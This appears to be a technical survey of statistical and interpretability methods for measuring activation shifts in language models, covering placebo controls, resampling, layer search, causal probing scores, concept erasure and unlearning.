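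The opposite problem arises when a placebo contains part of the real treatment, because subtracting its result then removes part of the effect. *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) describes such a case. Critics had used placebo groups to question whether scientists publish more after adopting language models, but actual adopters were overrepresented in those groups by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.5.

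#### Subtracting the shift on other inputs

Researchers can also compare two kinds of input instead of two interventions. Nakamura took the displacement between a base model and its chat version on each harmful prompt, and subtracted the mean displacement on harmless prompts. Before this subtraction, the main direction of the displacements had a cosine similarity of 0.18 to 0.39 with the refusal direction, even when both models used the same chat template. The subtraction raised it to 0.50 for Qwen, 0.77 for Llama and 0.86 for Gemma.

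Some of this agreement follows from the definitions. The refusal direction here is the chat model's mean activation on harmful prompts minus its mean on harmless ones. The average corrected displacement equals that difference minus the same difference in the base model, so its cosine with the refusal direction will be high whenever the base model's difference is small.

Harmless inputs are also an imperfect baseline, because fine-tuning changes activations on them too. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that fine-tuning models on the word game Taboo moved their activations about three to five times as far on Taboo prompts as on neutral ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* identified the topic of training from activation differences on unrelated text, so subtracting the movement on neutral prompts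 removes part of what the model learned along with the noise.

The result can also depend on the scale of measurement. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) points out that trends that are parallel on one scale are usually not parallel on another. Suppose fine-tuning adds 1 to a probe's raw score for every prompt. A harmful prompt goes from 0 to 1 and a harmless one from −3 to −2, so the difference-in-differences is zero. But if the probe converts its scores to probabilities, the harmful prompt rises from 50% to 73% and the harmless one from 5% to 12%, an apparent effect of 16 percentage points.

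Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, showed that trends are parallel on every scale essentially only if part of the population receives the treatment as if at random and the rest would not have changed over time without it. Harmful and harmless prompts don't generally satisfy this condition. Running every prompt through both a real and a placebo model avoids the problem because the two groups of inputs are identical, though the size of the estimated effect still depends on the scale.

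### Length and content in few-shot prompts

Subtracting the shift caused by a placebo can change a study's conclusion. A few-shot prompt contains worked examples of the task, which usually improve a model's performance but sometimes worsen it. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, tested whether performance worsens because the examples push activations too far. Ovcharov measured the shift as 1 minus the cosine between activations with and without examples. Because the examples made prompts five to eight times longer, Ovcharov also replaced them with a placebo, random text of equal length, and subtracted the resulting shift.

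In Llama 3.3 70B, the examples caused a shift of 0.319 and random text caused a shift of 0.252, leaving 0.067 attributable to the examples' content. In Granite 8B, the shifts were 0.610 and 0.087, leaving 0.523. Across the 12 models, the shift from random text was 11% to 79% as large as the shift from the examples.

Ovcharov reports that the raw shift hardly predicted how much examples improved accuracy on news classification (a correlation of 0.20), while the content part predicted it fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.65 across ten models). The published figures for individual models give a rank correlation of about 0.41 for the raw shift, so the placebo seems mostly to have strengthened an existing relationship. Without Granite, the correlation for the content part falls to 0.50.

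Subtracting one cosine distance from another also ignores direction. If random text and real examples move an activation in different directions, the difference between the two distances doesn't measure the shift due to content. Directly comparing the activation after real examples with the activation after random text would be better.

### Padding as a placebo for prompt adaptation

Aleksandrov and colleagues used padding to test which internal measures can distinguish a useful prompt from one that is merely longer. With 1,000 training examples, Gemma 2 2B scored 0.61 out of 1 at labelling toxic comments with the original instruction, 0.66 with the rewritten one, 0.80 with prompt tuning and 0.81 with prefix tuning. Padding lowered the score but reproduced several internal signs of adaptation.

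One sign was the failure of the frozen probe. It degraded similarly under padding, so its failure doesn't show that a prompt has changed anything useful. Other measures gave these results:

| Measure | Rewritten instruction | Prompt tuning | Prefix tuning | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of squared displacement common to all inputs, layer 6 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| The same share at layer 18 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
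| Cosine with original activations after centering, layer 18 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.85 |

A large shared displacement is not specific to adaptation. But measured by cosine, padding moved activations less than any of the three methods did. Padding matched the length of a prompt but not the size of the displacement, so we can't tell from it whether an equally large but useless change would look the same.

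#### The mean displacement

Next, the researchers tested whether the displacement could produce the improvement. They added the mean displacement to the original model's activation at the last token of the prompt and calculated how much of the gain in score this recovered:

recovered gain = (score after adding it − original score) / (adapted score − original score)

For prefix tuning, the mean displacement recovered 1.9% of the gain, and so did a random direction of equal length. For the rewritten instruction, the mean displacement recovered 2.3% and the random direction 2.4%, but the intervals were wide because the gain was small. This test was not reported for prompt tuning.

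The added vectors were small, at most 20% as long as the activation, while prefix tuning moved activations at layer 18 by roughly their whole length. Stronger constant shifts also failed. Adding the full mean displacement at the last layer lowered the score below the original in all six models tested. A constant vector trained to imitate the adapted model at every generated token scored 0.60 for prompt tuning and 0.54 for prefix tuning, compared with 0.62 for the original prompt in that test.

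#### The recovery score for individual inputs

Displacements specific to each comment worked much better. In this experiment, the researchers compared two adapted prompts, a source S and a target T. For each comment, they took the difference between the two activations at layer 20 and added it to the source run. They then measured how close the probabilities for the next token came to those of the target run:

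R = 1 − Σ KL(p_T ‖ p_patched) / Σ KL(p_T ‖ p_S)

p_S, p_T and p_patched are the next-token probabilities in the source run, the target run and the altered source run, and the sums are over comments. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical probabilities and grows as they become more different. A recovery score R of 1 means the altered run matches the target, 0 means it is no closer than before, and a negative score means it is further away. If the total divergence falls from 2.0 to 0.34, R is 0.83.

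The recovery score, averaged over both directions of transfer, was 0.92 between the rewritten instruction and prompt tuning, and 0.83 between the rewritten instruction and prefix tuning. High scores are somewhat expected here because adding h_T − h_S to h_S gives h_T, so the method replaces the source activation with the target activation. At the last layer, this would give a score of exactly 1, and only five layers remained after layer 20. The test also covers only the first generated token. Using the difference from another comment as a placebo would show how much of the recovery depends on the particular input.

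A further experiment gives better evidence that the input matters. The researchers trained an affine map to predict the displacement at the last layer from the original model's own activation, and applied it at every generated token. On complete answers, the map recovered 89% of the gain from prompt tuning and 79% of the gain from prefix tuning. The constant vector that failed was trained on the same objective, so the difference must come from the part of the map that depends on the input.

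### What to resample

Each of these estimates needs a confidence interval, usually computed with the bootstrap, which resamples the data with replacement, recalculates the estimate, and repeats this thousands of times. Ciaperoni and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of whole prompts and kept each prompt's results from different models together, which preserves the pairing.

Resampling individual tokens would make the interval far too narrow, because tokens from the same prompt are correlated. With m tokens per prompt and a correlation of r between tokens in a prompt, the variance of the mean is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be for independent tokens. For 100 prompts of 200 tokens each and a correlation of only 0.1, this factor is 20.9. The 20,000 tokens then give as precise a mean as about 960 independent ones, and the true standard error is 4.6 times the one calculated by assuming independence.

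Prompts can depend on each other too. If a dataset contains ten paraphrases of each question, the bootstrap should draw questions and keep all ten paraphrases together. Roth and colleagues' general rule is to group data at the level where the treatment is independently assigned, which for fine-tuning is the training run. An interval computed from 93 prompts on one trained model applies only to that model, so a claim about the training method requires several runs. Roth and colleagues warn that standard methods perform poorly with few groups, so three seeds are a useful check but a weak basis for an interval.

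Cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a probe on most of the data and tests it on the rest, raises a similar problem because the training sets overlap. With eight folds, any two training sets share six sevenths of their examples. Dividing the standard deviation of the eight results by √8 treats them as independent and usually understates the uncertainty. A safer method is to resample groups of prompts and repeat the whole cross-validation for each resample, keeping all copies of a prompt in the same fold so that no prompt appears in both training and test data.

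### Searching through layers

Researchers often measure a shift at every layer and report the largest. Suppose nothing changed, and each of 32 layers gives an estimate with a standard error of 0.1. If the errors are independent and normal, the largest estimate will average about 0.2. Neighbouring layers are correlated, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

The simplest remedy is to choose the layer on one set of prompts and measure the shift on another. Aleksandrov and colleagues added the mean displacement from prefix tuning at every generated token, but they chose the layer and strength on the same 500 examples they used for scoring. Their estimate that this recovered 7% to 10% of the gain is therefore probably a little too high.

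Significance tests have the same problem. With 32 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³² = 81%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates this with a BERT model with random weights. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and correlated the main components of its activations at each layer with sentiment. Several correlations were significant, although the network had learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found "activity" in a dead fish for the same reason.

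Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests limits false positives across layers, but it is too strict when the layers are correlated. A permutation test of the maximum accounts for this correlation. For each prompt, a program randomly decides whether to swap the results of the real and placebo interventions, and makes the same swap at every layer. It then calculates a t statistic for the difference at each layer and keeps only the largest in absolute value. Repeating this 999 times shows how large the maximum t statistic tends to be by chance. If the real maximum is 2.9 and 80 of the 999 random maxima are at least as large, the p-value is (1 + 80)/(999 + 1) = 0.081. Tested alone, that layer would have had a p-value of about 0.004.

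*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea in a permutation test that compares models, applying each random shuffle of the inputs to all layers at once.

A probe also predicted sentiment from the random BERT's activations with better than chance accuracy, probably because a random network still passes on information about which words a sentence contains. Correcting for multiple tests does not fix this problem. The remedy is to compare the probe's accuracy with that of a probe trained on a random network's activations, rather than with chance.

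### Showing that nothing changed

A non-significant difference doesn't show that a model stayed the same, because a small or noisy study can miss a large change. Roth and colleagues make this point about economists who test for parallel trends before a treatment and take a non-significant result as proof. In another example, the urgent-care rate of the placebo model trained on correct medical advice rose by 7.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4.3 to 18.3. Ciaperoni and colleagues had set 10 points as the smallest change that matters, and the interval includes changes almost twice that size.

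In an experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, adding the words "but it's probably something serious" made the original model recommend urgent care more often. The words had little effect on the model trained on harmful medical advice and no significant effect on a placebo model trained on creative writing. The paper concludes that the loss of sensitivity is not specific to the medical training. However, the difference between the two fine-tuned models was −3.2 points, with an interval from −12.9 to 7.5, so a difference of more than 10 points remains possible.

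To show stability, researchers need an equivalence margin, the largest change they will treat as negligible. They choose it before seeing the results, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies inside it. The usual test at the 5% level uses a 90% interval. For the placebo trained on correct advice, that interval runs from about −2 to 17 points, so the model fails the test with a margin of ±10 points. With 93 prompts, the interval extends about 9.5 points on each side of the estimate, so even an estimated change of 1 point would have failed. Four times as many prompts would halve the interval's width, and any estimate within 5 points of zero would then pass.

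The margin should depend on how much harm a change would do. Suppose a probe flags 1% of harmless prompts, and its users could tolerate 2%. If the scores are normally distributed, the rate reaches 2% when every score rises by 0.27 standard deviations. So 0.27 would be a sensible upper limit, and a probe is stable enough for that use if the interval for its shift stays below 0.27.

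## Separating intended from collateral change

A placebo helps show how much of a shift an intervention caused, but not how much of it was intended. Suppose researchers edit a model's activations so that it treats a sentence's subject as plural instead of singular. If the edit also disturbs other properties, a change in the model's output could come from those disturbances or from the intended change in number.

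Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, give each intervention two scores. Completeness measures how fully the intervention changed the target property, and selectivity measures how little it changed other properties. Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" for a different quantity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on a real task and its accuracy on a control task.

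### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

Both scores come from validation probes, which play no part in the intervention and only measure its result. For each input, a probe gives a probability for every value of a property, such as 0.7 for singular and 0.3 for plural. The total variation distance between two such lists of probabilities, P and Q, is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |Pᵢ − Qᵢ|

It is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

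When researchers want to give a property a new value, the ideal result P\* has probability 1 for that value. If P′ is the probe's output after the intervention, then

completeness = 1 − TV(P′, P\*)

When they want to remove the property, the ideal result gives all k possible values the same probability. No output can be further than 1 − 1/k from this ideal, so a normalising term stretches the score to run from 0 to 1:

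completeness = 1 − k/(k − 1) × TV(P′, P\*)

For a property that should stay the same, the comparison is with the probe's output P before the intervention:

selectivity = 1 − TV(P′, P)/m

Here m is the furthest that P could have moved. Canby and colleagues define it as the larger of 1 − min(P) and max(P), but 1 − min(P) is never the smaller of the two, so m is simply 1 minus the lowest starting probability. Both scores are averages over inputs, and selectivity is also an average over the non-target properties. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two:

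reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

Suppose the target probe gives the desired value a probability of 0.9 after an intervention. The distance from the ideal is 0.1, so completeness is 0.90. The probe for another property moves from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.5, 0.5), a distance of 0.2. The furthest it could have moved is 0.7, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.7 = 0.71. Reliability, the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, is 0.80.

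The harmonic mean penalizes interventions that do well on only one score. An intervention that does nothing has a selectivity of 1 and a completeness near 0. The ordinary mean of these scores is about 0.5, but the harmonic mean is close to 0.

Selectivity measures change in the probes' outputs, whether or not information is lost. If the non-target probe had moved from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.9, 0.1), selectivity would again be 0.71, although the probe's prediction would have become more certain. Because the distances are calculated separately for each input, opposite changes don't cancel, so even random noise lowers the score. A random displacement of the same length as the intervention's shows how low selectivity falls from disturbance alone.

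### Separate data and uncorrelated labels

Many interventions use a probe to decide which way to push an activation. Measuring the result with the same probe would be as circular as measuring steering along the steering vector. A new probe trained on the same examples would share many of the first probe's accidental errors. Canby and colleagues therefore trained the probes that guide interventions on 40% of their sentences, trained validation probes on another 40%, and used the remaining 20% for testing.

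Correlated labels cause a different problem. The test sentences resembled "the boy with the keys locks the door", with the verb hidden. The target property was the grammatical number (singular or plural) of the subject, "boy", and the non-target property was the number of the noun just before the verb, "keys". In the test set, the second noun was plural about 29% of the time after a plural subject and 14% after a singular one. A probe for the second noun's number can therefore gain accuracy by relying partly on the subject's number. An intervention on the subject's number would then change this probe's output even if it didn't change the representation of the second noun, and the intervention would look less selective than it is.

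To prevent this, Canby and colleagues trained the validation probes on a subset of sentences in which the two properties were independent. They left the correlation in the data for the intervention probes, because researchers often can't remove it.

Independent labels make a probe more likely to rely only on the target concept's features, but they don't guarantee it. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) created conditions that strongly favoured learning only those features, and the probe still gave weight to others.

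### Results on BERT and Llama 3

Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT, including these three:

- INLP (iterative nullspace projection) trains a linear classifier for the property, erases the direction it uses, trains another classifier on what remains, and repeats.
- AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes the activation across their boundaries, to the side of the new value.
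- FGSM (fast gradient sign method) uses a small neural network as its probe. It moves every coordinate up or down by the same amount, choosing whichever direction makes the new value more likely.

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) used the same scores on newer models in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*. They also introduced HDMI, a method that needs no probe to guide it. HDMI changes the activation to raise the model's own score for one next word, such as "are", and lower its score for another, such as "is".

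Here are results from both studies for interventions on the subject's number at the last layer. The BERT figures use the strength that gave each method its highest reliability.

| Model | Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| BERT | FGSM | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| BERT | INLP | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
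| Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

AlterRep beat FGSM on both models, but this ranking doesn't always hold. In BERT's first nine layers, FGSM and similar methods were more reliable than AlterRep. In the much smaller Pythia-70M, AlterRep's selectivity was only 0.32, and its reliability was 0.49, compared with 0.61 for FGSM. The selectivity scores for BERT and Llama aren't directly comparable, because Khorasani and colleagues added a third value to the non-target property for sentences without a second noun.

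HDMI's advantage depends on lowering the old word's score as well as raising the new word's. When Khorasani and colleagues only raised the new word's score, completeness on Llama fell from 0.94 to 0.74, while selectivity stayed at 0.81.

### Why removal is hard to score

INLP's completeness of 0.33 may exaggerate how much information about the subject's number survived, because validation probes learn from real sentences, in which every subject is either singular or plural. Researchers have no examples of a subject that is neither, so they can't train or check a probe on one. Canby and colleagues consider this a likely reason for the low scores, and see it as a problem with the idea of removing a property from an activation.

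Completeness can be misleadingly low when an intervention removes all the information a probe uses. Suppose a linear validation probe computes w·h + b with b = 2, and an intervention erases exactly the part of the activation along w. Every input now has a logit of 2, which the probe converts to an 88% probability of "plural". The output no longer depends on the input, so AUC is 0.5, but completeness is only 1 − 2 × 0.38 = 0.24.

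The right target for removal also depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to hide a property from future classifiers has to assume they will be trained on the altered activations. If those activations contain no information about the property, the best a classifier can do is give each value a probability equal to its frequency. About 70% of the subjects in the BERT test set were singular, so removal would ideally leave a probe that always gave "singular" a probability of 0.7, but its completeness would be only 0.60. The AUC of a frozen probe and of a refitted one is therefore more informative than completeness for measuring removal.

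### LEACE and the smallest possible movement

*LEACE* (2023) avoids this problem by defining removal without reference to an existing probe. It requires the altered activations to have zero covariance with the property's labels. For a property with two values, both classes must therefore have the same mean activation. No linear classifier, even one trained on the altered activations, can then achieve a lower average loss than the best one that ignores the activation.

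Many affine maps satisfy this condition. LEACE is the one that moves activations the least, measured by average squared distance. For two classes, its general formula reduces to

r(h) = h − [Δμᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) / (Δμᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δμ)] Δμ

where μ is the overall mean, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and Δμ is the difference between the class means. The expression in square brackets is a score along the direction that best separates the classes, and the movement is along Δμ.

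In the earlier two-coordinate example, the class means differ by Δμ = (2, 1) and the within-class standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. If the classes are equally common and the overall mean is zero, erasing the component along Δμ makes the class means equal and moves activations by an average squared distance of 4.5. LEACE also makes the means equal, but the average squared distance is 2.25. If the label of every input is known, shifting each class by half of Δμ toward the other reduces this to 1.25. The LEACE paper calls this version Oracle LEACE. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that ordinary erasure along Δμ is the same as LEACE when activations have a mean of zero and equal variance in every direction.

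*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that, despite this guarantee, a property can remain detectable within groups of inputs. Suppose that, along some direction, women score 1 higher than men among nurses and 1 lower among professors. If the groups are the same size, the overall averages for women and men are equal, so LEACE leaves this direction unchanged. A classifier that is also given the person's profession can still use it to predict gender. Equal class means also don't guarantee an AUC of 0.5 for every linear score, and the guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers.

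LEACE minimizes movement without distinguishing harmless movement from harmful movement. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes a related method, SPLINCE, which also requires activations to keep their covariance with a second label that the user wants to preserve. This can require a larger movement but protects a property that LEACE might damage.

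### Collateral change in answers, probes and features

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, look for collateral change in a model's answers. They give the model a prompt such as "Paris is in the continent of" and replace the part of the activation thought to represent the continent with the same part from a text about Tokyo. The intended result is that the model answers "Asia". They then make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". This gives two scores:

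- Cause is the share of answers about the target attribute that switch to the other city's value.
- Isolation is the share of answers about other attributes that stay the same, averaged over those attributes.

The overall score is the average of its two component scores. On Llama 2 7B, the best method tested, which was trained for both goals at once, scored 60% on entities not used in training. Features from a sparse autoencoder scored 49%. An intervention that does nothing scores 50% if the model answers every prompt correctly, so the overall score means little without the two component scores.

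Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, use probes instead, in a test called targeted probe perturbation. They train one probe for each of several classes, such as accountants, architects and dentists. They then set the sparse-autoencoder features most relevant to one class to zero and measure how much accuracy each probe loses:

score = average loss for the targeted class's probe − average loss for the other probes

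If the accountant probe loses 25 percentage points and the others lose 3 on average, the score is 0.22. Losses of 40 and 18 points would give the same score, so the score doesn't show how large either loss was.

The test is also noisy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran it five times on the same dictionary with different random seeds. With 50 features set to zero, the average score was 0.094 and the standard deviation was 0.021. If two dictionaries were each tested once, their scores would have to differ by about 0.083 for the difference to be reliable, which is almost as large as the average score. With 500 features set to zero, scores fell as dictionaries trained longer, although scores on a good measure should rise. RAVEL's overall score was much steadier, with an average of 0.706 and a standard deviation of 0.001.

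Scores from targeted probe perturbation are also hard to compare between models. Karvonen and colleagues found higher scores for dictionaries trained on a language model with random weights than for those trained on a normal model. They warn that this comparison is misleading because probes on the random model were less accurate to begin with. Comparing scores from before and after fine-tuning can mislead for the same reason if the accuracy of the original probes changes.

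Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, counts the features that steering disturbs at a later layer. Duan added the direction of one feature at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, then counted how many features in a fixed panel of frequently active features at layer 20 changed in activity by more than 0.05. Duan divided this count by the size of the change in the model's output scores, so that a steered feature wouldn't look worse just because it had a stronger effect.

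Duan then tested whether statistics collected before steering could predict these side effects. Per unit of output change, steering disturbed 0.209 panel features when the statistics predicted a clean feature and 0.281 when they predicted a messy one. Both groups changed the output by about 12.8 units, so these rates correspond to roughly 2.7 and 3.6 disturbed features. In similar comparisons, the difference was smaller in GPT-2, very small in Gemma 2 2B and not significant in Pythia-70M.

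A raw count of changed features includes the intended changes. Steering a feature for French text should activate later features for French text, but Duan's method counts these activations as collateral. It also ignores changes below its 0.05 threshold, so a hundred changes of 0.04 add nothing to the count.

| Design | What counts as collateral | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | A non-target probe's probabilities change | Properties without a probe |
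| RAVEL | Answers about other attributes change | Changes too small to alter an answer |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Other classes' probes lose accuracy | Changes that don't affect accuracy |
| LEACE | Activations move at all | Which properties the movement affects |
| Duan's feature count | Later features change by more than 0.05 | Rare features and many small changes |

### Spillover between overlapping directions

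Some collateral change, called geometric spillover, follows from the angle between two directions. If the cosine of that angle is 0.3, moving an activation 5 units along one direction changes its score along the other by 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 units, even if the intervention does nothing else.

For a target direction v, another direction w and a displacement δ, subtracting the spillover leaves the excess change:

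excess = w·δ − (w·v)(v·δ)

If the score along w rises by 2.1 units when the spillover is 1.5, the excess is 0.6. If it rises by only 0.4, the excess is −1.1, so something else in the intervention lowered the score. The excess is also the dot product of w with δ⊥, the part of the displacement perpendicular to v. A steering vector along v always produces zero excess at the layer where it is added, so the excess is more useful for fine-tuning, new prompts and later layers.

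At later layers, the model's own computation also affects the result. For small movements, Duan approximates the change in a later feature j as

Δuⱼ ≈ α gⱼ·d

where α is the steering strength, d is the direction added, and gⱼ is the gradient, which shows how sensitive feature j is to movement in each direction. Overlap between d and gⱼ therefore predicts side effects. In GPT-2, features whose directions lay close to those of many other features did disturb more features later on, with a rank correlation of 0.47. In Pythia-70M and Llama 3.1 8B, the best single predictor was instead how strongly a feature's direction affects the model's output scores directly.

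Researchers can avoid spillover by moving the activation in a direction perpendicular to w. To get the same 5-unit change along v, the movement must be 5/√(1 − cos²) units long. That is 5.24 units when the cosine between v and w is 0.3, but 11.5 units when it is 0.9, and the longer movement is more likely to disturb something else.

Predictable spillover can still do harm, because a change of 1.5 units affects the later layers whatever its cause. How much it matters depends partly on its size relative to the usual spread along w. Separating spillover from excess change mainly helps in deciding what to fix. Large spillover is a reason to choose a different steering direction, while a large excess means that the intervention did something besides move the activation along v.

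### When a correlated change is damage

Huang and colleagues found pairs of attributes that no method could fully separate. Changing a city's country also changed its language, and changing its latitude also changed its longitude. All five methods that used labelled data had difficulty separating the same pairs, so the entanglement probably comes from the model rather than from a particular method. In another case, changing a city's continent also changed its time zone 62% of the time.

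RAVEL counts all of these as failures of isolation, but some of them are reasonable consequences. If Paris were in Asia, it would be in a different time zone. If it were in Japan, it would have to be in Asia, and a model that still placed it in Europe would be inconsistent. Whether its language should change is less clear, because a French-speaking city in Japan is unlikely but possible.

Whether such changes are damage depends on the purpose of the intervention. Researchers trying to find which part of an activation represents the continent need the time zone to stay the same. Someone who wants to teach the model a new fact needs the facts that follow from it to change too.

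A correlation between two features doesn't by itself justify a change in one when the other is edited. Plural subjects often appear with plural second nouns, but changing "boy" to "boys" in "the boy with the keys" leaves "keys" plural. If the edit makes the model treat "keys" as singular, the model misrepresents the text.

One way to separate intended from collateral change is to run the unaltered model on the text that the intervention is supposed to imitate. Suppose an edit that makes "boy" plural moves some other score by 1.5 units, and rewriting the sentence with "boys" moves it by 1.2. Most of the change is then the model's normal response to a plural subject, and only the remaining 0.3 might be damage. This check isn't possible when no such text exists, such as when an edit makes the subject neither singular nor plural.

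### Choosing which properties to check

A selectivity score covers only the properties that researchers measured. The BERT study measured just one non-target property, so a method could have scored well while damaging the model's representation of verb tense or word meaning.

The choice can also make the test trivial. On a task about gender, with prompts such as "John walked because", Khorasani and colleagues measured selectivity with a probe for the type of preposition near the end of the prompt. All four methods scored 1.00 on both models, probably because these prompts contain no such preposition and the correct answer was always "none". Selectivity can also be high because a probe was inaccurate before the intervention and its output barely depends on the activation. The BERT study's non-target probe was 88.4% accurate before any intervention, so an intervention could have lowered its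 accuracy.

A useful panel includes properties with directions or labels similar to the target's, because they are the most likely to change. It should also include any property whose loss would matter in practice, even if it seems unrelated to the target. Researchers should choose the panel before they see the results, or they may keep only the properties that came out well.

A broader measure can catch damage that the panel misses. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (Stoehr, Du and colleagues, 2024) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the model's probabilities for all possible next words before and after the intervention. This covers every property that affects the next word, but it doesn't show which one changed, and it includes the intended change in the answer.

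Averaging over a panel of properties can hide serious harm. If nine properties have a selectivity of 1.0 and the tenth has 0.2, the average is 0.92. With a completeness of 0.95, reliability would be 0.93, although the intervention nearly destroyed one property. Adding ten more unaffected properties would raise the average selectivity to 0.96 without making the intervention safer. Reports should therefore list the score for each property and highlight the lowest. With many properties, the lowest score will look poor partly by chance, so it should be compared with the lowest score under a placebo.

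An average can also hide differences between inputs. An average selectivity of 0.95 could mean that every input changed slightly or that one input in twenty changed completely. In the second case, the affected inputs could all be of one kind, such as text in another language, and the intervention would be unusable for them.

### The trade-off at different strengths

Most interventions have an adjustable strength, such as how far AlterRep pushes the activation, the step size in FGSM, or the number of directions INLP erases. Canby and colleagues found that greater strength generally increased completeness and reduced selectivity. In RAVEL, replacing a larger part of the activation likewise tended to raise the cause score and lower the isolation score.

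A single result is therefore one point on a curve. Reliability helps to choose a point, but it weights completeness and selectivity equally. A completeness of 0.9 with a selectivity of 0.7 gives the same reliability (0.79) as the reverse, although the first is better for removing a dangerous ability and the second is better for a minor change of style.

Stoehr and colleagues mapped the trade-off between changing a model's answer and leaving other words' probabilities alone. They trained interventions on GPT-2 with many different settings and plotted the Pareto front, the set of results that no other result beats on both goals. Some interventions added vectors to the model's activations, and others only multiplied existing activations by a number. Each kind supplied about half of the front. The added vectors generally did better on the training prompts but often lost much of their effect on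 new ones, so the front should be plotted using prompts that were not used in training.

Another approach is to set a limit on side effects in advance. Karvonen and colleagues did this when they tested whether sparse-autoencoder features can remove dangerous biology knowledge. They tried many settings and kept only those that preserved more than 99% accuracy on unrelated subjects, counting only questions the original model could answer. They then took the lowest biology accuracy among the remaining settings as the result. Setting a limit suits practical decisions, but a different limit may change the ranking of methods.

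Comparisons at a single strength can mislead for the same reason. In GPT-2, the features that Duan predicted to be clean had fewer side effects per unit of output change at strengths of 0.5 and 1, but this advantage weakened at a strength of 2. Suppose one method has a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.7, and another has 0.6 and 0.9. Each is better on one measure, so comparing them requires increasing the strength of the second until its completeness is also 0.9. If its selectivity then falls to 0.5, the first method is better for large changes, while the second may still be better for small ones.

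## Whether a measured shift changes what the model computes

A model's activations can shift a lot without affecting its answers. It is also possible for the answers to change while the information behind them stays in place. Measuring the shift doesn't distinguish these cases. Even the correlation between persona-vector shifts and a model's traits needed an intervention to support it.

The first mismatch arises because later layers ignore some directions. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call these directions the behavioural null-space. A displacement v belongs to it if

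f(h + v) = f(h)

for every activation h in a chosen set, where f is all the computation that remains. Suppose the rest of a model uses only the first of two coordinates. Moving an activation from (1, 0) to (1, 50) turns it by 89° and makes it 50 times as long, but the output stays the same.

### Suppressed knowledge after unlearning

Machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training data, can produce the second mismatch. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested whether unlearning removes knowledge or only suppresses it. They briefly fine-tuned each unlearned model and checked whether its accuracy returned.

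One method, gradient ascent, trains the model to predict the unwanted text worse. The researchers applied it to Yi-6B in 100 successive requests, using paper abstracts and computer code. Accuracy on this text fell from 78.9% to 9.1%, then rose to 80.0% after relearning. With a learning rate six times as high, accuracy fell to zero and relearning raised it only to 2.1%.

Accuracy collapsed in both models, so it was a poor guide to which one would recover. The distance the activations had moved was more informative. Xu and colleagues measured this distance in the plane of the original model's first two principal components and averaged it over layers. Before relearning, it was about 12 in the model that recovered and 133 in the one that didn't.

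The recovery doesn't prove that the specific knowledge had survived, because the researchers retrained the model on the same text they had tried to make it forget. They report that a tenth of that text was enough to restore performance, which makes it less likely that the model learned everything anew. But accuracy on other text, which had also fallen from 65.5% to 6.2%, returned to 65.0%, so the retraining may have repaired a general ability to predict text. Giving the same training to a model that had never seen the unwanted text would help show whether the specific knowledge had survived.

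A single request did less damage. CKA stayed near 1 at every layer, and relearning largely restored accuracy. This fits suppression, although CKA can miss rotations and changes in low-variance directions.

A method that updates only influential weights came closer to erasure. It cut accuracy on the unwanted text from 78.9% to 27.8%, and later training on unrelated data raised that accuracy only to 31.5%. Accuracy on other text also fell, from 65.5% to 51.4%. However, the researchers did not test this method by retraining on the unwanted text, the fastest way to restore accuracy in their other tests.

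### Patching and stitching across checkpoints

Activation patching can show where a difference between two models lies, which relearning can't do because it changes the weights. Researchers run both models on the same input, copy the activations at one layer and some token positions from one model (the donor) into the other (the recipient), and let the recipient finish its forward pass. They calculate the share of the difference that the patch transfers in the same way as the recovered gain in the prompt experiments, with the recipient's score as the starting point and the donor's as the target. If the recipient scores 0.34, the donor 3.09 and the patched model 2.59, the share is 82%.

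Stitching joins the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another. It is equivalent to patching every token position at the layer where they join. A model and its fine-tuned version share a coordinate system, so researchers can usually join them without a map between the two.

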